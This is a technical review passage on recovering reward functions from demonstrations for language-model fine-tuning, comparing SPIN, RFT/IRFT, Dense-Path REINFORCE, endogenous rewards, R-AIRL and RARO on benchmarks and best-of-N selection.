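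They trained separate and implicit reward models on the same preferences, starting from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The separate models did better on paraphrased or translated test responses, while the implicit models did as well or better on new subjects (mathematics and code). The representation therefore seems to help a reward model recognise familiar qualities in new wording. A discriminator must do this when it scores the policy's own text, but the representation doesn't make the reward reliable on every new task.

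Cai and colleagues expect the discriminator to need at least the policy's ability, and their final method uses one model for both. A discriminator stronger than the policy could pass on knowledge that neither the demonstrations nor the policy contained. The reward would then contain something SFT missed, but the improvement would come partly from the stronger model, so a fair baseline would let SFT learn from that model's responses as well.

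## Does a recovered reward improve a model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations?

A recovered reward usually improves the model modestly on tests of general chat ability, as it did in most experiments from 2024 and 2025. In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on a set of demonstrations by SFT, recovered a reward from the same set, and used it to train the model further on its own responses. The equivalence between SFT and IRL leaves two main explanations for the improvement. The SFT model may have stopped short of the demonstrators' behaviour, so the second stage brings it closer. Or the second stage may carry the model past that behaviour in a way that happens to score well. The experiments seldom distinguish between these explanations.

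### Reward learning in 2024

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, proposed one algorithm with a separate reward model and one without. The first, Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), pairs each demonstration with the policy's own response to the same prompt and updates the reward model to score the demonstration higher. After $K$ updates, RFT trains the policy against the new reward, and it repeats this cycle $T$ times. In the experiments, however, $T$ was one. RFT trained the reward model on the whole dataset and then trained the policy.

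In the main test, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters first went through SFT on 160,000 replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An outside reward model then scored the replies, and the top 10,000 were used for further training. Starting from the same checkpoint, RFT on those 10,000 produced higher-scoring responses than further SFT did. The same reward model scored these responses. Both methods trained on the same replies, so this didn't favour RFT directly, but the result measures how well each method learned to produce responses that one reward model scores highly.

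The researchers got a more informative result with Anthropic's data, which records which of two replies a person preferred. They trained only on the preferred replies. On test prompts, the SFT model still gave the rejected replies a higher probability, while models trained with either new algorithm gave the preferred replies a higher probability.

The second algorithm, Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT), reads the reward from the policy as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so that raising a response's reward and raising its probability become the same operation. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, had already reached almost the same procedure by thinking of training as a game between two versions of a model. In each round of their method, SPIN, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$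 to every prompt. A copy then trains to favour the demonstration $y$ by minimising

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(-\lambda\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big]\Big)\Big)$$

The bracket grows as the demonstration becomes more probable and the model's earlier response becomes less probable. The trained copy then generates the responses for the next round. IRFT uses a loss of the same form but generates fresh responses $T$ times during training. IRFT is the first round of SPIN when $T=1$ and the first two rounds when $T=2$. SPIN is therefore the special case of IRFT in which the model seldom generates new responses.

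Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. They used 50,000 prompts from the same set. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of six tests with fixed answers, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Two tests accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 60.92 to 59.99.

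One example suggests that the model learned the demonstrators' phrasing but not their caution. The prompt is a question about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with growth nearby, and the demonstrator declines to answer for lack of current data. After three rounds, the model opens with a similar disclaimer but then gives precise growth forecasts, which it attributes to a 2019 report by PwC.

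Li, Li and colleagues repeated SPIN on the same starting model, with partly different scoring rules, and saw a smaller rise, from 59.48 to 61.02 after two rounds. The best version of IRFT reached 61.03. How often the model generated responses mattered little. Over two passes through the data, it averaged 60.32 with one generation, 60.71 with five and 59.85 with eight. Over four passes, it averaged 61.02 with two generations, 61.03 with ten and 60.25 with sixteen. On the smaller Pythia model, the average was 37.27 after SFT and 37.69 in the best of the other settings, a difference too small to mean much.

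SPIN has an awkward feature that matters for the later methods too. Chen and colleagues prove that if a round of training reached its exact optimum, the next model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for most rounds, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose the demonstrators favour one answer over another by 5 to 2, and the model is indifferent between them. The exact solution would favour the first answer by about 9,500 to 1. In log-odds, the model would overshoot the demonstrators and end up nine times as far from them as it began. An exact round brings the model closer to the demonstrators only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. SPIN presumably works because two passes at a very low learning rate leave the model far short of the exact solution. Chen and colleagues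 also raised $\lambda$ to 5 in the last round, as the model approached convergence.

### Alternating between reward and policy

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate reward model and, in each cycle, updates the reward model and then the policy.

Their first experiment used TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task. The 10,000 demonstrations came from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and the learner was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24 per cent of the time after SFT, and 33 per cent of the time after training on the recovered reward. The reward model also became better at predicting which summaries people had preferred, although its training data contained no human preferences.

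Some of that knowledge of preferences may have come from the demonstrator, whose training had already built human choices into its summaries. SFT was also at a disadvantage because the researchers drew prompts from the whole TL;DR dataset but made demonstrations for only 10,000, so the reward stage could train on prompts that SFT never saw. The demonstrator could easily have summarised more posts, and a comparison with SFT trained on those extra summaries as well would have been fairer.

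For UltraChat, they started from another Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on that data, and ran two cycles. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores out of 10.

| | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 60.03 | 39.88 | 42.96 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, second round | 59.84 | 24.79 | 53.37 | 3.29 |
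| Recovered reward, first cycle | 61.73 | 39.65 | 50.77 | 6.33 |
| Recovered reward, second cycle | 62.76 | 41.24 | 53.34 | 6.60 |

SPIN had scored 6.16 on MT-Bench after its first round, so the second round lowered its score sharply. The separate reward model avoided this drop and gave a steadier improvement, though TruthfulQA again accounted for more than half of the leaderboard gain. The mathematics score barely changed, so the large GSM8K gain that Chen and colleagues saw doesn't appear to be a general effect of contrasting demonstrations with a model's own responses.

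Zeng and colleagues also tested their reward model, learned from general dialogue, on RewardBench, where it had to pick the better of two responses. Its average accuracy rose from 55.9 per cent before reward training to 69.8 per cent after the second cycle. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37.3 to 79.6 per cent, but accuracy on safety questions, which include judging when to refuse, fell from 62.2 to 48.9 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

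### Paying a reward for every token

Li, Vu and colleagues, who had proved that SFT is equivalent to inverse soft-Q-learning, introduced Dense-Path REINFORCE in October 2025. The method does not train a reward model.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on 100,000 prompt–response pairs from Open-Orca, a public dataset, and save a copy halfway through. Call the halfway copy $\pi_{\text{half}}$ and the finished model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and freeze both.

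2. Start the policy as another copy of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and let it answer the same prompts, once each.

3. Give each token in the answer the reward

$$\hat r_t = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

4. For each token, add up the rewards from that point to the end of the answer, and change the token's probability in proportion to the total.

A token that had probability 0.2 halfway through SFT and 0.3 at the end receives a reward of about 0.41. A token that became less likely in the second half receives a negative reward. In one example, Li, Vu and colleagues changed a correct overtime pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, and the rewards for most of the surrounding text stayed about the same.

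The halfway copy is essential because log-probabilities are never positive. If $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone were the reward, extra tokens could only lower the total reward, and the policy would learn to stop early. Without the halfway copy, the trained model lost to the SFT model in 11 of 12 comparisons. Subtracting the copy's log-probabilities may introduce a milder bias toward longer answers. While the policy is still close to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the expected reward for the next token is the KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ from $\pi_{\text{half}}$, which is never negative, so longer answers earn more on average. Language-model judges often favour long answers, and the paper does not report average answer lengths before and after training.

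Li, Vu and colleagues tested the method on four pretrained models. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's on three sets of prompts, with ties counting as half a win. "End-only" training used the same total reward but gave it all at the last token.

| Base model | Training after SFT | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | LIMA win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
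| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | – | – | 5.74 |
| | SPIN | 55.2 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 5.81 |
| | End-only reward | 57.9 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 5.96 |
| | Reward per token | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | – | – | – | 6.83 |
| | SPIN | 55.5 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 6.98 |
| | End-only reward | 55.9 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 7.09 |
| | Reward per token | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | None | – | – | – | 5.23 |
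| | SPIN | 58.3 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 5.45 |
| | End-only reward | 46.6 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 5.14 |
| | Reward per token | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | – | – | – | 5.32 |
| | SPIN | 58.6 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 5.47 |
| | End-only reward | 65.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 5.48 |
| | Reward per token | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.54 |

The per-token version beat the SFT model in all 12 comparisons, with win rates between 55 and 67 per cent. On 300 to 500 prompts, a win rate near 60 per cent has a standard error of two or three points. The advantage over SFT is therefore unlikely to be chance, but on Gemma and Qwen, much of the advantage over giving the reward only at the end could be.

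In principle, it shouldn't matter whether the reward is given at each token or all at once at the end. The end-only version also credits each token with rewards from earlier tokens, which it couldn't have affected, so this adds noise to the update without changing its average. Yet on Mistral, the end-only version did worse than SFT and the per-token version did clearly better. Li, Vu and colleagues found a similar effect when they restored the value terms that cancel in theory, which lowered the win rate by 2 to 9 points. Rewards with the same best policy thus produced quite different models, so a failed experiment of this kind may reflect noisy training more than an uninformative reward.

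They also checked whether the gain depended on the sampling temperature. On the LIMA prompts, the trained model beat the SFT model at every temperature they tried, though by slightly less at a temperature of 1. A change in temperature alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gain.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

| Experiment | Writer of the demonstrations | Scorer of the gain |
|---|---|---|
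| RFT | Anthropic's language models, with people choosing between replies | A reward model |
| IRFT | OpenAI's language models | Fixed answers |
| SPIN | OpenAI's language models | Fixed answers and a language model |
| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | A Pythia model trained on human preferences | GPT-4o and a reward model |
| Zeng and colleagues, dialogue | OpenAI's language models | Fixed answers and a language model |
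| Dense-Path REINFORCE | OpenAI's language models | GPT-4o and other language-model scoring |

Models generated all the responses in these demonstrations, so the experiments are closer to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, than to learning from human experts. A model's responses are also likely to be more uniform than those of many human writers, which makes it easier to find a reward that explains them.

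When GPT models write the demonstrations and GPT-4o compares the results, as in the last row, a policy can win by moving closer to the style of GPT models. That may be what a developer wants from distillation, but it is weak evidence that human readers would prefer the answers. The tests with fixed answers are more reliable evidence, and on those tests 7-billion-parameter models gained between 1.5 and 5 points.

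### Where a reward drawn from the model itself leads

Dense-Path REINFORCE takes its reward from the model it is meant to improve, and its second stage uses no new prompts or responses from the demonstrators. Whether this is circular depends on the halfway copy.

Adding up the token rewards over a whole response gives $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})$. Put this into the solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the SFT model as the reference policy, and the best policy is

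$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In logarithms, and leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

$$\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}-\log\pi_{\text{half}}\big)$$

The optimal policy continues the change that SFT made between the two checkpoints, and $\beta$ sets how far. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the probability of the first rose from 0.4 at the halfway point to 0.5 at the end. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy moves one more step of the same size in log-odds, which raises the probability to 0.6. With $\beta=0.1$, it moves ten such steps, which raises the probability to 0.98.

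So the reward contains a record of the direction in which training was moving, which the finished SFT model lacks. That direction comes from the demonstrations, so the argument that IRL adds no information about the demonstrators still holds. Whether going further in that direction improves the model depends on what it was learning in the second half of SFT. The reward encourages more of the same, whether that was careful reasoning or a mannerism or error in the data.

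Li, Vu and colleagues set the weight of their KL penalty to 0.00001. If the penalty pulls the policy towards the SFT model, as is usual, the formula would continue the change for 100,000 steps and leave the policy with practically one answer to each prompt. The trained models clearly didn't reach that point. As with SPIN, a low learning rate and limited training must have kept the policy near its starting point, so the results depend on when training stopped. Li, Vu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much of a gain in the recovered reward carries over to the true reward, but the bound is useful only if the recovered reward is already accurate.

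Win rates were highest when the halfway copy had been trained on about half of the data, which is consistent with the formula. A copy from early in SFT produces large, noisy rewards that mix basic format changes with later refinements, while a copy from near the end is so similar to the finished model that little reward remains.

### Rewards inside instruction-tuned models

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same link with inverse soft-Q-learning to any language model and needs no second checkpoint. Its "endogenous reward" for a response amounts to the model's own log-probability of that response, multiplied by a constant.

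They tested the recovered reward on RM-Bench, where a reward has to pick the better of two responses. The reward derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6 per cent for the best way of asking the same Qwen model to judge. But Qwen's developers had trained this model on preferences as well as demonstrations, so its probabilities may reflect both. Accuracy was 91.2 per cent on safety and 84.7 per cent on chat, but only 56.7 per cent on mathematics and 53.2 per cent on code.

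Li, Xu and colleagues switched to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reinforcement learning and rewarded it using log-probabilities from a frozen copy of itself. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4.

With one model as both the reward and the reference policy, the halfway copy drops out of the formula. Taking the constant as one, the optimum is

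$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

This only sharpens the model's existing distribution. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Li, Xu and colleagues used, the exponent is 101, so the best policy nearly always gives the response that was already most likely under the model. If that response is wrong, the reward makes the mistake more frequent. They also warn of self-reinforcing biases.

The gain in mathematics may have come more from tidier answers than from the reward's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the paper's printed example, the original model fails to solve a problem and drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. A reward made of log-probabilities penalises every extra token, so it discourages rambling whether or not the reasoning is correct. Both models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Always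 taking the original model's most likely token would have been an easy additional baseline.

Li, Xu and colleagues expect more than this because of the older argument that a cloned policy's errors compound. Their version again compares worst cases, and it measures error by the largest mismatch in log-probability at any token in any context, which could be enormous for a real model. They argue more convincingly that extracting a new reward from the trained policy and training again would change nothing, because that policy is already the best one for the reward it was trained on.

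Other researchers use differences in log-probability as token rewards during RLVR. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes two such methods: PRIME, which compares a reward model with a reference model, and SPRO, which compares the policy with a reference model. When a verifier also marks the final answers, it adds outside information about correctness. This removes the circularity, but it also means that the demonstrations are no longer the only source of the gain.

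### Would more supervised fine-tuning do the same?

If the recovered reward mainly continues what SFT was doing, more SFT might produce the same gain. Chen and colleagues tested this with another pass over UltraChat200k, which lowered their model's leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23. When they fine-tuned Mistral from the start for three passes, the second and third added less than one point, while the first round of SPIN added 2.66. Longer training therefore didn't reproduce SPIN's gain for that model and data. However, they didn't report a search over SFT learning rates, and the second pass may have failed because its settings suited a first pass.

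Li, Vu and colleagues didn't compare Dense-Path REINFORCE with a longer run of SFT or with SFT at a different learning rate. They used the same SFT settings for all four models, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and 256 examples per update. At that batch size, one pass through 100,000 examples takes only about 390 updates, so the SFT models may well have had more to learn. Zeng and colleagues didn't test longer SFT either.

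SFT and reward training would behave alike until the model gives a response as often as the demonstrators do. SFT then stops raising that response's probability, but the reward in Dense-Path REINFORCE comes from two frozen models, so it keeps pushing in the same direction. If the probability of held-out demonstrations rises during the reward stage, the SFT model was undertrained, and if it falls while the win rate rises, the policy has gone beyond imitation. Nobody has reported this measurement for Dense-Path REINFORCE.

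Reinforcement learning may not even be necessary to continue the change. The formula for $\pi^*$ can be approximated one token at a time by combining the probabilities of the two checkpoints while the model writes. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, came close to testing such an alternative. Their method, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT and then freezes both the original weights $W$ and the change $\Delta W$ that SFT made. For each token and each part of the network, a small gate sets a number $\lambda$, and the network computes

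$$Wh+\lambda\,\Delta W h$$

from its internal state $h$. A value of 1 keeps the SFT model as it is, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the change, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 takes it further. Only the gates learn in this second stage, and their sole aim is to make the model's predictions less uncertain.

SCALE recovers no reward and generates no responses during training. It averaged 37.84, 43.60 and 36.57 per cent on mathematics with three Qwen models, 1.9 to 6.1 points above DFT, a form of SFT that gives less weight to low-probability tokens. It also had the best average on code for all three. Li, He and colleagues found that letting the gates do more than weaken the change was important to the result.

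This makes it plausible that part of the improvement researchers credit to a recovered reward comes from correcting how strongly SFT changed the model. SCALE doesn't test this directly, because it either extends or undoes the change at each token separately, and because reducing uncertainty is a form of sharpening, which helps only where the model already tends towards the right answer. A direct test would compare Dense-Path REINFORCE with well-tuned longer SFT and with a simple combination of the checkpoints' probabilities, using the same demonstrations and the same pair of checkpoints throughout.

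## Does the recovered reward help choose among answers without further training?

The recovered reward usually helps choose among answers, though the typical gain is a few points, and a majority vote often does better on questions with one short answer. The standard test is best-of-$N$, in which the model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the one the reward scores highest becomes the answer. The model's weights don't change, so a poor result can't come from unstable training or from stopping training at the wrong moment. Both possibilities made the results of SPIN and Dense-Path REINFORCE hard to interpret.

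The outcome still depends on the candidates. If a model gets a question right 10 per cent of the time, selecting from 16 attempts with a perfect reward would succeed with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81 per cent. If all 16 attempts are wrong, or all are equally good, no reward can help. Best-of-$N$ is also a milder test of the reward than training is. It can only select a response that appears among the $N$ samples, so it can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as it was. Training can greatly increase the probability of responses that the model almost never wrote, and the reward may score those wrongly.

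### Choosing what to contrast

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) used best-of-$N$ to test which examples a discriminator should learn from. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations in reply to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harmless replies and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the helpful ones.

Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator to tell the initial model's outputs from the SFT model's. It chose better responses, as scored by publicly available reward models, than discriminators that contrasted either model's outputs with the demonstrations. They tried leaving out the demonstrations because GPT-4 differs from a small model in phrasing and formatting as well as quality, and a discriminator can succeed by learning the differences in phrasing and formatting alone. This problem should be worse when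 the demonstrations are contrasted with the SFT model's outputs, because SFT has already narrowed the gap in quality, which makes phrasing and formatting easier to use for telling them apart.

There is a simple reason why this can work. At its optimum, the reward from such a discriminator is

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)$$

This reward is the same as the one in Dense-Path REINFORCE, except that it uses the initial model instead of the halfway copy. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore also shifts the output further in the direction that SFT moved the model.

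On the harmlessness prompts, the demonstrations scored 1.70 on average and the SFT model's responses 1.79. Using the recovered reward to choose the best of 10 responses raised the score to 2.17, and the best of 50 raised it to 2.33, while SPIN scored no higher than 1.77 in three rounds. On the helpfulness prompts, selection scored 0.751, just above the demonstrations' 0.735. These comparisons are tilted toward selection, because best-of-50 generates 50 responses per prompt, while SPIN and the demonstrations each provide only one.

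Sun and van der Schaar also trained a reward model on the human preferences in Anthropic's data, and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses selected using each reward. On harmlessness, GPT-4 favoured the response selected with the demonstration-based reward in 42 per cent of cases and the one selected with the preference-based reward in 23 per cent. On helpfulness, it favoured the demonstration-based selection in 32 per cent and the preference-based one in 38 per cent. The remaining comparisons were ties. Performing about as well without any preference labels is a good result, but GPT-4 had written the demonstrations as well as judging the responses. The preference-based model had also been trained on replies from Anthropic's models, and here it scored text in a different style.

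A later experiment shows that a discriminator's accuracy guarantees little. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained simple discriminators to distinguish demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. They used eight features of each response, such as length, topics and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Given a random demonstration and a random model response, the discriminators scored the demonstration higher 83 per cent of the time for replies to adults and 91 per cent for replies to children.

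Yet the highest-scoring of 16 responses beat a randomly chosen one in only 58 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. For adults the figure was 54 per cent, which could be due to chance. All 16 candidates came from the same model, so they may have differed little in the traits that set them apart from GPT-5.1's writing. Wiliński and colleagues also found that the candidates were very similar, so choosing among them could make little difference.

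### Choosing among worked solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) ran the broadest test on reasoning, described in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, runs the adversarial loop on demonstrations that include the reasoning. They used demonstrations written by people for GSM8K and generated by language models for MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and MedReason (medicine). For each of three models, they trained rewards that score a solution once at the end ("sparse"), every 15 tokens ("interval") or at every token ("dense").

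In 26 of these 27 combinations, the solution with the highest reward out of 16 was right more often than a random one from the same 16. The largest gain was 17.4 points and the median was 2.5. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro with the sparse reward, where accuracy fell by one point. Many of the smaller gains are within the margin of error, but their direction is consistent.

The choice of training examples also affected selection. R-AIRL counts a policy's solution as a good example when its final answer matches the demonstration's, and counts deliberately corrupted demonstrations as bad examples. Good and bad examples therefore both include writing by the policy and by the demonstrators, so style is less useful for telling them apart. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, selection gained 4 points without answer matching, 8 with it, and up to 18 once the researchers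 added corrupted demonstrations. Each policy had trained on its own reward, so the candidate answers differed between runs and the gains don't measure the discriminator alone. Matching also uses the demonstrations as an answer key, which isn't possible with a collection of essays.

Fanconi and colleagues then tested whether a reward works outside its training setting. They used interval rewards built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each trained on one of the three datasets, to choose among solutions from a Qwen2.5-7B model after SFT. Accuracy rose in all 18 pairings of a reward with a set of questions, including the 12 where the questions came from a dataset the reward wasn't trained on. Rewards trained on medical questions improved GSM8K accuracy by 12.1 points with Llama and 13.0 with Qwen3. Rewards trained on GSM8K gave exactly the same two gains, which is unusual enough to be worth rechecking.

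Medical demonstrations teach little arithmetic, so the transferred rewards presumably relied on knowledge already in the underlying language models, or on general signs of a sound solution, such as steps that follow from one another and a clear final answer.

### Taking a vote instead

When answers are short enough to compare, a developer can return the most common one. Majority voting needs no reward model, so it is the baseline that reward-based selection should beat. Reward-weighted voting combines the two methods by weighting each solution according to its reward and returning the answer with the largest total weight. If three solutions with weight 0.2 each reach the answer 18 and two with weight 0.5 each reach 24, majority voting returns 18, but weighted voting returns 24 because its total weight is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for 18.

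Fanconi and colleagues compared these methods on solutions from SFT models. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a single solution was right 70.1 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage-point gain over that figure with the sparse reward.

| Solutions sampled | Highest probability under the model | Majority vote | Highest reward | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
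| 3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

With two solutions, a vote can only agree or tie, so nearly all the gain comes from the reward. By five solutions, majority voting does better than choosing the solution with the highest reward. With 16 solutions, it did better in 13 of 18 cases across all three models and all three kinds of reward on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The weighted vote did best overall, but at 16 solutions it beat a plain majority by an average of only 0.8 points. On questions like these, the recovered reward is most useful when a developer can generate only a few solutions.

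### Letting the critic run a tournament

Cai and colleagues choose among answers using the pairwise discriminator, or critic, from their final method, RARO. This can also be used for poems and reports, where majority voting is impossible because answers rarely match word for word. They put 16 answers through a knockout tournament in which the critic judges each pair four times and the winner advances. The tournament takes 15 matches and 60 judgements, each with written reasoning, so it takes far more compute than scoring each answer once.

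On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the tournament raised accuracy from 41.6 to 53.6 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 47.5 to 57.9 per cent for the 3-billion model and from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent for the 7-billion model. To gauge how much improvement was possible, Cai and colleagues also took 16 answers from models trained by RLVR and used the answer key to choose among them. That added 15.2, 20.0 and 10.7 points at the three sizes, compared with 12.0, 10.4 and 10.6 for the tournament. The critic therefore achieved a good part of the available gain, although the two sets of candidates came from different models.

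It's less clear how much of the critic's skill came from the demonstrations. Under the same tournament settings, the original 3-billion-parameter model rose from 39.4 to 49.7 per cent, gaining nearly as much as RARO. If that model judged its own answers, it could already tell good solutions from bad ones before adversarial training. The original 7-billion model gained 6.6 points and the 1.5-billion model lost 2.7, so training probably helped the critic most at the smallest size. A comparison with majority voting would have been useful here too, since DeepMath answers are easy to count.

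The tournament also helped more on tasks whose answers are easier to check. On Countdown, where checking takes a line of arithmetic, it raised RARO from 54.4 to 75.0 per cent. It helped least on poetry, the task that most needs an alternative to voting. Judged by GPT-5, the 7-billion model's poems beat the human originals 25.0 per cent of the time with or without a tournament, and the 1.5-billion model's win rate rose only from 7.8 to 8.2 per cent. The 3-billion model improved the most, from 17.2 to 21.9 per cent, but that gain is within the margin of error.

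### Ranking well and training badly

R-AIRL's largest gain from selection, 17.4 points, came from one of its worst policies. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the dense reward scored only 38.4 per cent on GSM8K, and choosing the best of 16 solutions raised this to 55.7. A single solution from the SFT model was still much more likely to be right. A weak policy leaves more room for improvement, so the size of the gain alone is weak evidence that the reward is good.

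Applying the rewards to the SFT model's solutions gives a fairer comparison, because the candidates are then the same for all three.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Accuracy of the policy it trained (%) | Accuracy when choosing among 16 SFT solutions (%) | Chance of scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85.8 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| Interval | 78.8 | 78.4 | 70.1 |
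| Dense | 38.4 | 81.2 | 71.4 |

The sparse and dense rewards were almost equally good at choosing among existing solutions, but the policies trained on them ended up 47 points apart. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's failure in training to noise in its token-level scores. Selection is less vulnerable to a reward's mistakes because the SFT model generated the candidates without using the reward, whereas training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the reward overrates.

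A kind of reward can also be poor at choosing among answers but useful for training. Wiliński and colleagues' feature-based reward was only slightly better than chance at choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's responses, but a reward of the same kind worked well for training a different model, Qwen2.5-3B. The SFT version of that model beat the original in 79.0 per cent of decided comparisons, and further training on the reward raised this to 85.8 per cent. During that training, the discriminator kept learning from the policy's new responses, which a fixed reward used for selection can't do. A best-of-$N$ result is therefore good evidence of how a reward ranks one set of candidates, but it is a poor predictor of the results of training on that reward.

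### Finding the wrong step

A reward that scores every token might also show where a solution goes wrong. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions from the Qwen2.5-7B SFT model and inserted one error into each by changing an arithmetic operator or a number, leaving the final answer unchanged. They then guessed that the error was at the token where the reward fell most sharply.

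With the dense rewards, the guess fell within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, which was 36 to 54 percentage points better than chance. The highest figure in the paper, 86.1 per cent, comes from an interval reward and counts any guess within seven tokens of the error, which would happen 56 per cent of the time by chance.

Inserted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. R-AIRL's discriminator had trained on GSM8K solutions corrupted in much the same ways, with altered operators and numbers, so the test resembled its training. An inserted error is also inconsistent with the text after it, which still follows from the original number. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps usually build on it and look consistent. For natural mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues give examples in which the reward drops at the first wrong step, but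 they don't report a success rate.

Reliable step scores would let a model abandon a bad solution early instead of finishing it. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversarially learned step reward this way. In beam search, for example, the model proposes several next steps, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. Selecting with this reward worked better than selecting with reward models trained on labelled steps. However, the reward was trained on the model's own solutions after their final answers had been verified as correct, so the result depends on a verifier and doesn't show that human demonstrations alone could support such a search.

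## Can the recovered reward alone teach tasks with checkable answers?

A recovered reward alone can teach some of these tasks, and it works nearly as well as a verifier when answers are easy to check. Three research groups have trained models with only a recovered reward, without first fine-tuning them on the demonstrations, and it beat SFT in most of their comparisons. A fourth group trained on a discriminator's score alone and saw little or no improvement.

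Tasks like multiplication are useful for testing a recovered reward, even though a verifier could supply the reward instead. Researchers can withhold the verifier during training and use it afterwards to count correct answers. Unlike many of the chat results, these results don't depend on a language model's preferences.

### Comparing each answer with the demonstration

In RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, the discriminator sees two answers at a time. One round of training runs as follows.

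1. The policy writes 16 attempts at each question, each with reasoning and a final answer.

2. The training program drops the reasoning and puts each final answer beside the demonstrated answer to the same question. The discriminator is the same language model working from a different prompt. It writes out its own reasoning and then outputs a verdict, which either picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie.

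3. The discriminator earns 1 for picking the demonstration, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. The policy earns 1 if the discriminator picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

4. GRPO updates the shared model on both sets of rewards, with a KL penalty.

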